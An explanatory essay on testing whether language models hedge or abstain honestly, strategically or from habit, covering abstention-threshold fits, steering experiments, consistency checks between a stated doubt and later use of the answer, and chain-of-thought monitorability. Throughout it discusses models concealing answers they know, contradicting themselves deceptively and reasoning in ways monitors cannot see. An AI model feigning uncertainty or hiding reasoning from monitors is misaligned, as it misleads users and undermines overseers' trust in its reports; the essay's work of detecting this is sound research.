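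Offering bets for points works only if the assistant weighs the points against whatever it gains from being vague, which it may not do when the stakes are hypothetical. If it says "about 50%" but larger prizes lead it to bet on its answer, that is evidence of strategic hedging. But an assistant that always bets as if it were 50% sure would make the same choices as an honest assistant that is 50% sure, so no series of bets could tell them apart.

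## Whether internal confidence drives the decision to abstain

Bets can show that a model hedges more when hedging pays. They can't show whether the payoff made the model less sure of its answer or made it require more certainty before answering. A two-stage picture of abstention separates these possibilities. The language model first forms a confidence signal *C* for its best answer, and a policy then compares the signal with a threshold *T*:

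Pr(abstain) = σ((*T* − *C*)/*τ*),

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and *τ* controls how gradual the switch from abstaining to answering is.

Suppose the coding assistant's confidence is 0.8, its threshold is 0.6 and *τ* is 0.1. It then abstains 12% of the time. If its confidence falls to 0.5, it abstains 73% of the time. If its confidence stays at 0.8 but its threshold rises to 0.9, it also abstains 73% of the time. Someone who sees only the replies can't tell whether confidence fell or the threshold rose.

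In honest abstention, the model declines to answer because its internal confidence is low. In strategic abstention, the confidence signal is intact, but the threshold for answering rises when hedging is advantageous. In habitual abstention, training has tied a high threshold to certain wordings or formats.

### Recovering the threshold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran et al., *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tested in four phases whether internal confidence drives the decision to abstain. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Next 80B and Gemma 3 27B. All date from 2024 or 2025, and the prompts asked for a single number without reasoning, so the results may not carry over to current reasoning models.

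In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. The researchers rescaled the models' answer probabilities to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, then used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence signal. Because they measured confidence before offering the option to abstain, the decision to abstain could not affect the signal.

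The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining. The researchers then fitted

Pr(abstain) = σ(*β*₀ + *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*D*),

where *D* is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that answered the question correctly. The implicit threshold is the confidence at which the model is equally likely to answer or abstain, which is −(*β*₀ + *β*₂*D*)/*β*₁. For Gemma, the coefficients were 2.692, −5.575 and −0.837, and the average *D* was 0.66, so the threshold was (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66)/5.575, or about 38%.

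| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Abstention when offered | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |

DeepSeek abstained three times as often as Gemma, although it could answer more of the questions correctly. Its higher threshold helps explain the difference. GPT-4o's threshold is less certain than the others. The paper's coefficients for a fit without the difficulty term put it at 56%, even though difficulty had little effect on GPT-4o's abstention.

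Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstention much better than anything else the researchers tried, with a standardised effect about ten times that of question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, or any feature of the question's wording and topic. This is some evidence that abstention isn't a habit triggered by particular kinds of question, but the wording features captured only 23% of the variation between questions. Confidence also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. In Gemma, activations recorded in the first phase still predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for token probabilities and stated confidence. They couldn't identify what extra information the activations contained.

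The prompt also makes the thresholds hard to interpret. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one, and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". A model that believes the warning should become less confident, while the advice should raise its threshold. The confidence scores came from the first phase, which had neither sentence, so the fitted threshold includes both effects. Some of the apparent caution may therefore be an honest response to false information.

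### Steering the signal

In the third phase, the researchers tested whether confidence causes abstention by using activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. They calculated the direction as the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 questions where its best answer was much more probable than abstaining and its average activations on 25 questions where the margin was small.

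On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as it answered many more questions.

A mediation analysis then divided the effect of steering between a changed signal and a changed policy. The change in signal, measured as the rise in the best answer's probability minus the rise in the abstain option's probability, accounted for 67.1% of the effect. The change in policy, measured as the difference in abstention at the same level of confidence in the best answer, accounted for 26.2%.

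This division is less informative than it looks, because the signal measure includes the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The measure is therefore almost the same as the decision, and a change in threshold alone would register as a change in signal. The steering direction has the same problem, because it came from the same margin. The experiment shows that steering controls abstention, but not that Gemma became less sure of its answers. A cleaner test would remove the abstain option, apply the same direction, and measure confidence in the forced answer.

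### Changing the threshold by instruction

In the fourth phase, the prompt told models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. First-phase confidence and the threshold had similar effects on GPT-4o's abstention (standardised effect sizes of 1.09 and 1.03), as we would expect if the model compares the two.

However, the comparison was biased toward caution. A model that is 80% confident and follows the rule should switch from answering to abstaining at a stated threshold of 80%. DeepSeek switched at about 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at 46%. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the stated threshold was 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a low chance of being right can't justify those abstentions.

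They could reflect a habit, but the prompt also described abstaining as seeking advice from an "oracle" model, which may have made abstaining more likely at any threshold. Wording also affected Gemma, which rarely abstained with the prompt used for the other models, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. A tester therefore can't assume that an implicit threshold measured for one model with one prompt will hold if either changes.

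The fourth phase also shows why testers should measure confidence in a different run from the decision. When the researchers took both from the same run, the stated threshold seemed to have little separate influence, because it had already shifted probability between the answers and the abstain option. A tester who measured confidence this way could mistake the effect of a higher threshold for real doubt.

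### Stated confidence as readiness to commit

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, although it was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a follow-up study in June 2026, Kumaran asked whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness at all. Each of eight models answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence in that answer. The model learned only afterwards that it could show the answer to a user or abstain. Four of the models reasoned in writing first.

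Kumaran calculated AUROCs for how well each confidence measure predicted the model's later decision to answer or abstain and how well it predicted correctness, then subtracted the correctness AUROC from the decision AUROC. For Qwen3 235B without reasoning, numerical confidence on factual questions predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.88 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.62, a gap of about 0.25. Token probabilities scored 0.67 for the decision and 0.73 for correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the gap averaged 0.16 for stated confidence and was indistinguishable from zero for token probabilities.

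A gap could appear even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, as long as the model abstained whenever the estimate was low. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models that didn't reason, what remained of the ten-phrase ratings still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer.

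A noisy estimate could also produce this result. If the model's estimate is too low for some correct answers, that error can affect both its rating and its later decision. The remainder would then predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct. The experiment can't distinguish a disposition to commit from a sincere but inaccurate belief.

A low self-report is weak evidence that a hedge is honest. If a coding assistant answers "hard to say" and then reports 40% confidence, both replies may come from the same tendency to avoid committing. A self-report of high confidence is more informative because it contradicts the hedge.

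Kumaran also looked for this readiness in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. A probe applied just after the model answered, before it saw the abstention question, predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. The decision probe's scores formed two clusters, and the smaller one held 15.7% of the questions, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained. This suggests that the decision is largely made before the policy stage begins. It can't be final then, though, because removing the cautionary sentences from the later prompt lowered abstention to 3.3%.

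### A test that needs no labels

Researchers who have labels can separate a model's ability to tell cases apart from its readiness to respond in a certain way, using signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers on which a model abstains and *F* the share of right answers on which it abstains. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well abstention separates wrong answers from right ones. The criterion, *c*, is higher when the model is more inclined to answer.

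In Kumaran's results, GPT-4o abstained on 84.6% of its wrong answers and 65.1% of its right ones with the cautionary sentences, and on 45.6% and 28.3% without them. Removing the sentences lowered sensitivity from 0.63 to 0.46 and raised the criterion from −0.70 to 0.34, so they mainly affected how willing the model was to answer.

Studies of related behaviours also find that the criterion can change with little change in sensitivity. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used steering to shift open models' willingness to act, without a significant change in sensitivity. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests when agents decline a task, the criterion rose from 0.49 to 0.76 between two generations of DeepSeek models, while sensitivity rose only from 1.27 to 1.32. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports a similar result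 for refusals of unsafe requests.

The threshold model could give a comparable division without labels. A tester would fit the model once with an incentive to hedge and once without, then check whether the signal or the threshold changed. No published study appears to have done this. Kumaran's comparison of prompts comes closest, but it didn't measure confidence again under the cautionary wording. That wording also mixed a false claim about the questions with advice to be careful.

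The test needs two runs per question in each condition: one where the model must answer, to measure its confidence signal, and one where it can abstain, to estimate its threshold for abstaining. When the tester is studying the effect of an incentive, both runs should include it. If the tester measured the signal only without the incentive, the fit would attribute all of the incentive's effect to the threshold, because the measured signal couldn't change.

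The original study used labels to rescale the probabilities and score difficulty, but the test doesn't need either step. A tester can use raw probabilities or answer concentration in both conditions. The threshold is then no longer a probability of being right, but a change in it is still informative. The fit is also weaker. For GPT-4o, raw probabilities and the control variables together explained 6% of the variation in abstention by the study's measure, compared with 15% when the probabilities were rescaled.

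The incentive must leave the user's stakes unchanged, because a higher threshold is justified when a mistake would harm the user more. Suppose the engineer always wants an answer if it is at least 60% likely to be right, and the tester changes only whether a grader penalizes wrong answers more than vague ones. If the assistant's answers are just as concentrated when it is forced to answer, but its threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the extra hedging is strategic. A third condition with cautious wording but no payoff would help identify habitual hedging, because the wording alone would raise the threshold if the hedging were a habit.

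The test doesn't work on some models because they don't fit the two-stage picture well enough. If the signal is fixed, raising the stated threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse. Moon used this rule as a check that needs no labels, and found that small open models broke it on up to 40% of questions. The test also fails if a model responds the same way to everything. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were AI-written and varied the share of AI-written texts they were told to expect. In 24 of 72 comparisons, the criterion didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer.

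Reasoning models pose a different problem because the probability of the chosen option is often close to 1 by the time they answer. When Kumaran interrupted Gemini 3 Flash 95% of the way through its reasoning, the average top probability already exceeded 0.99 on two of the datasets. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven comparisons on reasoning models, but it may reflect the same reluctance to commit that the test is meant to detect. The concentration of answers across complete reasoning runs is a better candidate for measuring internal confidence, although it takes more compute.

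A fall in the signal isn't proof of honesty either, because the fit would also count deliberately scattered guesses as honest uncertainty.

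## Reasoning and acting on an answer the model says it does not know

A model that gives inconsistent guesses when asked a question may still use the correct answer when another task requires it. A tester can check for this by setting a later task whose result depends on that answer, without asking the question again.

Suppose two project documents give different dates for the last full backup, 3 March and 3 May. A coding assistant has read the server logs, but when the engineer asks which date is right, it replies that it is hard to tell. A tester then asks it to fill in a maintenance form that includes the backup's age on 1 July, which is 120 days if the backup ran on 3 March and 59 days if it ran on 3 May. If the assistant enters 120 without comment, it has relied on the March date. The tester can detect this by knowing what age each date implies, even without knowing which date is right.

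When a model says it does not know a date but relies on that date to fill in a form, that is evidence that it does know. But a model that hedges out of habit might do the same, because a form lacks the wording that triggers its caution. As with bets, changing the penalty for a wrong date helps to separate habit from strategy. If the model stops hedging when the penalty is removed, but enters 120 days on the form either way, the hedging is probably strategic.

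### Matches that happen by chance

An assistant that picked a date at random would also enter 120 half the time, so the tester needs to know how often a model without the answer would do the same. The tester can measure this by deleting the logs and repeating the test. If the assistant enters 120 in 19 of 20 runs with the logs and 10 of 20 without them, it is 1.9 times as likely to enter 120 when it has the information. If it enters 120 in 17 of 20 runs without the logs, the ratio is only 1.1, and the assistant is probably using a default, such as the first date it reads. A tester can't delete facts that a model learned in training, but can ask similar questions about invented events.

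*Confident at the moment of action*, published in August 2026, includes a control of this kind. Players of Regent Chess win by capturing the opponent's Regent, the piece that holds royal status, and each player can secretly transfer that status to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and, in the same response, gave probabilities for which opposing piece was the Regent. The software logged every transfer, so these probabilities could be scored after the game.

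Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 91 captures on turns when it had named at least two candidates. The captured piece was on its list in 24 of them (26.4%). A permutation test put the rate expected by chance at 29.2%, so there was no sign that its stated beliefs guided its captures.

The main finding was that the model was overconfident, rather than that it feigned doubt. It made 62 captures after estimating a more than 50% chance that the piece was the Regent, and it was right once. Four other model configurations did better, ranging from 2 right out of 14 to 4 out of 8. The model probably had no better answer to conceal, because even a purpose-built tracker with full access to the game's internal state didn't reliably do better than assigning equal probabilities once transfers were possible.

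In one game, the model gave one square a 70% probability of holding the Regent, another 20%, and a third none. It then captured the piece on the third square, which was the Regent, and won. The paper attributes the capture to ordinary tactics, but without a control, a tester could easily conclude that the model knew where the Regent was and hid it. The age of a backup is a better test because it depends on little except the backup's date, whereas players capture pieces for many reasons.

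### A hard question followed by an easier one

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for contradictions between two answers that depend on the same fact. They listed who can contact whom and asked whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. For example, if Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice, then Lucy can't reach Alice because there is no link from Brandon to Anna. In the same conversation, they then asked about a shorter part of the chain with the same gap, such as whether Brandon can contact Anna.

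Their "deceptive behavior" score is the probability of a particular contradiction:

*δ* = Pr(first answer wrong and follow-up right).

Their "deceptive intention" score compares accuracy on complete and broken chains of the same length:

*ρ* = log[Pr("yes" | complete chain) / Pr("no" | broken chain)].

A model that gets 90% of complete chains right and 60% of broken ones has a *ρ* of log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, so it leans toward answering that a connection exists. A negative score means it leans the other way. To cancel any bias toward the word "yes" or "no", the researchers also asked whether one person *cannot* contact another, and combined the results for the two wordings with a geometric mean.

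They tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. For most models, both scores moved further from zero as the chains got longer, and models that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other. The table gives *δ* for OpenAI's models on chains of ten people. The last column gives the results when the follow-up repeated the question instead of shortening the chain.

| Model | Original wording | Reversed wording | Combined | Repeated question |
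|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.415 | 0.174 | 0.269 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.715 | 0.533 | 0.617 | 0.275 |
| GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.174 | 0.280 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.379 | 0.584 | 0.470 | 0.182 |
| o3-mini | 0.000 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| o4-mini | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The combined score can miss contradictions. It is zero for o3-mini, although the model contradicted itself on about 10% of the reversed questions. Wu and colleagues take the lower scores in the last column as a sign that asking twice doesn't fully explain the contradictions. But they also describe that control as adding the missing link. This would change the correct answer, so the control is hard to interpret.

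Many of these scores are compatible with honest error. A model that guesses on the long chain and always solves the short one would have a *δ* of 0.5. GPT-4.1 mini scored higher than that with both wordings, so guessing can't explain its results, but a shortcut could. A model that assumes long chains are complete and checks only short ones would get a high *δ* and a high *ρ* without gaining anything from its errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that neither score is conclusive alone, but they treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception, even though this shortcut would also produce them.

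Telling two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed pushed the intention score toward "yes" but barely changed how often the models contradicted themselves. That rate depended mainly on the length of the chain, as we would expect if difficulty caused the contradictions.

The models had to answer "yes" or "no", so their first answers were wrong rather than hedged. A test for hedging should also ask the easier question first, because an honest model will often fail a hard question and then solve an easier one. It is more surprising if a model says it can't answer a question and then completes a harder task that includes the same question as a step. The backup form is such a task, since the assistant has to settle on a date before it can count the days.

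### Whether the model had the answer when it hedged

The assistant might not have worked out the date until it filled in the form. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) makes this objection to Wu and colleagues' study, arguing that a model's reply to an easier question shows what it favours after reading that question, not what it believed earlier. Shkolnikov calls confusing the two "deferred commitment".

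Shkolnikov told two open models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so no run could contain a choice of its own. When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt had specified the secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Once a model had named a choice, its later answers matched it about 99% of the time. Therefore, only the first result that depends on the disputed answer is independent evidence. After the assistant has written "120 days", it will probably use the March date in every later task in the same conversation.

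The objection is weaker when the answer was plainly available from the start, such as when one line in the logs gives the date of the backup. If finding the date means comparing hundreds of entries, the assistant may not have worked it out until the form required it.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that models encode individual facts learned in training partly separately for different tasks, so a model may be able to use a fact in one task but not in another. Facts learned through generating text usually became available in other tasks too, but facts learned through other tasks were less likely to become available for generating text. A tester can check for this gap between tasks with similar facts that the model has no reason to hedge on. If the model often calculates the right interval from those dates but can't name them when asked directly, the same could be true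 of the disputed date.

The tester also has to decide whether to give the model the later task in the same conversation. The earlier hedge may influence the result there, but in a new conversation the model may reach a different answer. *Confident at the moment of action* cites a study of the party game Mafia in which asking again from the same saved state changed the answer 34.8% of the time. Asking for the belief and the action in one response, as the chess study did, avoids this problem, but the request for a belief may then affect the action. It is safer to run the test both ways and check whether the results match.

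Evaluators also need to sample the hedge more than once, because a single "hard to tell" could be an accident of sampling. Shkolnikov found that sampling sometimes returned a false answer even when the model had ranked the true one higher.

### Using an answer without believing it

The form has one box for the age of the backup, so even an assistant with no idea of the date has to assume one to fill it in. Its entry may therefore reflect a working assumption rather than a belief. The tester can reduce this ambiguity by adding a comments field or accepting more than one figure. An honestly uncertain assistant can then write "120 days if the March date is right, 59 if the May date is". If an assistant still enters only 120, that is better evidence that it had settled on March.

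*Believe It or Not* (2025) faces a similar difficulty in testing how deeply models believe facts that researchers have implanted in them. Its grading instructions distinguish going along with assumptions in the task from showing independent knowledge, including specific details that the task didn't supply. By this standard, "120 days" is weak evidence of a belief. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant added that the backup ran just before a server failure on 4 March, because that detail must have come from the logs.

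Models also use information they are supposed to ignore. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes scenes in which a model played a character who couldn't hear a remark, see an action or read a private message. The models often used the hidden content anyway, though they had nothing to gain from it. Averaged over four kinds of hidden content, the net rate was 60.7 percentage points even among replies where the model had correctly answered a check question about the character's state. Similarly, if the engineer tells the assistant to rely only on the two documents, it might correctly say that they don't establish the date but still enter the date from the logs in the form, because it failed to keep the logs separate from the documents rather than because it was hedging strategically.

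### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the logs date the backup to 3 March but replies that it is hard to tell, the tester has evidence of a withheld answer without setting another task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than looking at its actions and outputs alone. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that asking follow-up questions and reading the reasoning behind the replies also helps. A tester can therefore read the reasoning behind both the original hedge and the form.

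An assistant can name an answer in its reasoning without settling on it. If the assistant writes "3 March" and then notices that the logs are incomplete, its hedge is honest. If it settles on that date and then notes that a wrong date would get a bad rating, that suggests the hedge is strategic. If it settles on the date and hedges without giving a reason, the hedge could still be habit.

Reasoning that never settles on an answer is weaker evidence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes three properties of written reasoning: whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its output, whether it reflects how the model actually reasoned, and whether it matches the final reply. A reader can check the third by comparing the reasoning with the reply. But reasoning without an answer supports honest uncertainty only if it also has the first two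 properties, which the text alone can't show.

Wu and colleagues give examples of reasoning that was neither. Qwen3-235B listed a link that didn't exist among the real ones and labelled it "given". Qwen3-30B wrote that it had checked every path, although it hadn't mentioned everyone in the chain. On complete chains of 80 people, its reasoning mentioned an average of 72% of the names when its answer was wrong and 95% when it was right.

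The length of the reasoning suggests that some contradictions came from a lack of effort. On broken chains of 80 people, Qwen3-235B's first reasoning averaged about 15,000 characters when it later contradicted itself, compared with 36,000 across all its answers. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model takes shortcuts on hard problems that lead to deception. But a model that stopped early may never have found the right answer, in which case it would have had nothing to conceal. Similarly, in Ling and colleagues' logic problems, the reasoning behind abstentions supported the right answer about as often as the wrong one.

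Once written reasoning names an answer, it also influences what the model writes next. In Shkolnikov's experiments on a simulated stock trader, about 87% of the reasoning texts stated the eventual answer before Shkolnikov measured the model's preference, so the measurement partly reflected the model's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written. Shkolnikov corrected for this by cutting each text off just before the first sentence that committed to an answer. Similarly, a tester who sets a later task should remove the earlier reasoning from the conversation, or the assistant may copy the date from it.

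As models improve, the absence of an answer from a model's written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that the model doesn't know it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over what their reasoning shows. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's own testing that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

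Reasoning that settles on an answer is less affected by these changes, because a model that controlled its reasoning to hide an answer would be unlikely to write the answer down. The tester can check whether a particular model can find a date without writing it down by having the model fill in similar forms with written reasoning switched off. If the model still works out the right intervals, it can, and reasoning that never mentions a date is weak evidence that the model didn't have one.

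## Giving the model decisive evidence

When a coding assistant says it can't tell whether a database change will lose records, a tester can run the change on a copy of the database, paste in the record counts from before and after, and ask again. If the assistant hedged because it lacked information, it should now commit to an answer. If it hedged because vague answers are safer, it may keep hedging or find a new hedge, such as a warning that the live server could behave differently.

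After the model sees decisive evidence, a hedge that disappears is less informative than one that stays. An assistant that hedges to avoid blame has less reason to do so once the evidence makes a mistake unlikely, so it may commit to an answer as quickly as an honest one. A hedge that stays may be a habit rather than a strategy, which the tester can check by rewording the question. The tester also needs to know how much the evidence should change an honest assistant's answer.

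### The log-odds test

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. For a claim *H* and evidence *E*,

log [P(*H* | *E*) / P(¬*H* | *E*)] = log [P(*H*) / P(¬*H*)] + log [P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | ¬*H*)].

The left side is the log-odds of the claim after the evidence, and the first term on the right is the log-odds before it. The last term is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

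Suppose the record counts would match 99% of the time if the change is safe and 1% of the time if it loses records. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 99, and should raise an assistant's confidence that the change is safe from 50% to 99%, or from 20% to 96%. Evidence is decisive when its likelihood ratio is large enough to move any reasonable starting belief past the confidence level at which the user would want an answer. Log-odds measure this change better than percentage points do, because the same evidence raises a 90% belief to 99.9%, which is only about ten points.

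The tester can get the likelihood ratio from the model itself. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of a claim, the probability of some evidence if the claim were true, and the probability of that evidence if the claim were false. From these three numbers they calculated how probable the model should consider the claim after seeing the evidence, then compared the result with the probability the model reported. Testers can make this comparison without knowing the correct answers, but it is noisy. GPT-4o mini's typical error was about 20 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 27, even when the prompt included no one's opinion. A shortfall on one question is therefore weak evidence, and a tester has to average over many questions.

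Kumaran found that stated confidence partly expresses a readiness to commit, so a tester should also measure the token probabilities of a forced answer. If the probability of the answer the evidence supports rises as Bayes' rule predicts, but the assistant still says "about 50%", the evidence has affected its answer but not its stated confidence.

### Two coins that both look like 50%

An honest agent's estimate can also hardly change after new evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start by considering every bias of a coin equally likely. Ana has never seen the coin, but Ben has watched it land heads 50 times and tails 50 times. Both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. They then watch the coin land heads in 12 of 16 tosses.

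An observer who starts with a uniform prior, as Ana and Ben did, and has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses should put the chance of heads at

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Ana has seen 12 heads in 16 tosses, so she now puts the chance of heads at 13/18, or 72%. Ben has seen 62 in 116, so he puts it at 63/118, or 53%. Both have updated correctly, but a tester who expected every honest agent to respond like Ana would conclude that Ben was sticking to a safe answer.

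The difference is due to the tosses being evidence about the coin in general, which Ben already knew a lot about. Evidence about the particular toss would change both estimates equally. If a witness who is right 99% of the time reports that the next toss landed heads, both should say 99%. Similarly, a history of how other database changes turned out may barely change the estimate of an assistant that has seen thousands of them, but a trial run of this change on a copy of this database should change that estimate regardless of what the assistant already knew.

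### How much evidence a belief is worth

Unlike Ana's and Ben's, a language model's resistance to new evidence often doesn't match the amount of evidence it has seen. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates a belief's content, which is what it currently predicts, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. For an ideal observer, the weight equals the number of observations behind the belief, so Ana's belief has a weight of 0 and Ben's has a weight of 100.

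To measure weight, they gave models a set of coin tosses, added *m* new ones and asked for a prediction. They varied the share of heads in the old tosses (*π*) and the new ones (*κ*), and fitted

prediction = *c* + *aπ* + *Sκ*, with weight *w* = *m* × *a*/*S*.

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, which gives a weight of 64.

Nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters treated 64 coin tosses as if they were between 20 and 53 tosses when the prompt listed every outcome, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. This range is wide enough to mislead a tester. After 32 heads in 64 tosses and then 12 in 16, an ideal observer would estimate a 55% chance of heads. An otherwise ideal model would estimate 65% if it counted the first 64 tosses as 9, and 52% if it counted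 them as 151. None of the nine models had an incentive to stay near 50%.

The question's wording also changed how much new evidence affected the answer. Given a source's estimate of the coin's bias, Llama 3.1 8B ignored new tosses when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. When asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, it gave the same estimate as much weight as 54 observations. Under the first wording, no model revised a probability it had been instructed to assume. An assistant instructed by its system prompt to treat outcomes as uncertain might therefore keep hedging after decisive evidence because it is following that instruction.

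Written reasoning removed most of the error. When three of the open models reasoned first, they wrote down the totals and then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt contained the full list or only the totals. Among commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the full list. A tester should therefore let the assistant reason before it answers, and should state the evidence in a form that needs no counting.

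### Uncertainty as something an answer can cure

Supplying information can also test the reason a model gives for its hedge. A model stuck on a geometry problem might say that it doesn't know how to find the length of a side. *Diagnostic Uncertainty* proposes that a model is uncertain about something if its responses improve significantly once it is told that thing. If there are several such gaps, the earliest one in the model's reasoning counts. The researchers trained models on descriptions that passed this test. Supplying the information these models said they lacked gave 8% higher accuracy and a 20% larger reduction in the entropy of their answers than supplying the information named in descriptions obtained by prompting alone.

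The accuracy gain requires labels, but the reduction in entropy doesn't. van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, turns it into a ratio:

*ρ* = (*H*₀ − *H*) / *H*₀,

where *H*₀ is the entropy of repeated answers without the information and *H* is the entropy with it. The ratio is set to zero if the entropy rises or was zero to begin with. GPT-4o mini answered 400 reading questions ten times each, in at most three words, with and without the passage that contained the answer. The full passage removed about 80% of the entropy. Without it, the model's guesses at the theme of Super Bowl 50 included "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions". With it, the model always answered "Golden anniversary".

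Suppose the coding assistant says it can't answer because it doesn't know whether deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. The tester forces it to guess several times, supplies the missing fact, and then forces several more guesses. If the guesses varied before the assistant had the fact and agree afterward, the assistant really lacked that fact. If they already agreed beforehand, the missing fact doesn't explain the hedge.

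An assistant that receives the fact it asked for may then say it needs another. If this happens once, it is weak evidence of strategic hedging, because solving one step of a problem can reveal a difficulty in the next. The tester can reduce this ambiguity by asking for a full list of missing facts before supplying any of them. If the assistant keeps adding to the list while its answers when required to guess stay the same, that is stronger evidence of strategic hedging.

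Entropy can stay the same even when a passage changes the model's answer. When asked what "AFC" stands for, GPT-4o mini consistently answered Asian Football Confederation without the passage and American Football Conference with it. The passage corrected the answer, but the entropy was zero both times, so the ratio was zero too. About a tenth of the questions followed this pattern. A tester should record which answer the model gives as well as how often it gives it.

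A model may also fail to hedge when it lacks a necessary fact. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports results for DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions that depended on a definition the model hadn't seen. Disagreement between samples, entropy and stated confidence each separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.62. For common words with new meanings, the figures were between 0.46 and 0.56. If the assistant commits after receiving only part of the evidence, it may not have detected that some is still missing.

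### Overreaction and underreaction

Models make systematic errors when they update on evidence, even without an incentive to hedge. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* describes an experiment in which Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another model with a stated accuracy. The researchers invented the advice so that they could control its direction and strength. They hid Gemma's first answer from it and compared its change in confidence with that of an ideal observer. Gemma's confidence changed 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's when the advice opposed its first answer, but only 1.095 times as much when the advice agreed.

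Suppose a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The model's odds should fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7 ≈ 1.7, or 63% confidence. If its confidence falls 2.58 times as far as it should, it ends up at 37% and the model changes its answer. An honest model can therefore abandon a sound answer after weak criticism, so a tester who sees a new hedge after a challenge can't assume that the model is avoiding blame.

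The experiment also included advice with the recommendation blanked out, as a control for how much the model changes when someone merely asks again. With its earlier answer hidden, Gemma's confidence stayed almost exactly at the right level. With the answer visible, its confidence was 21 points too high on average. If an earlier hedge has a similar effect, an assistant may repeat the hedge because it is visible, so the tester should present the evidence in a new conversation.

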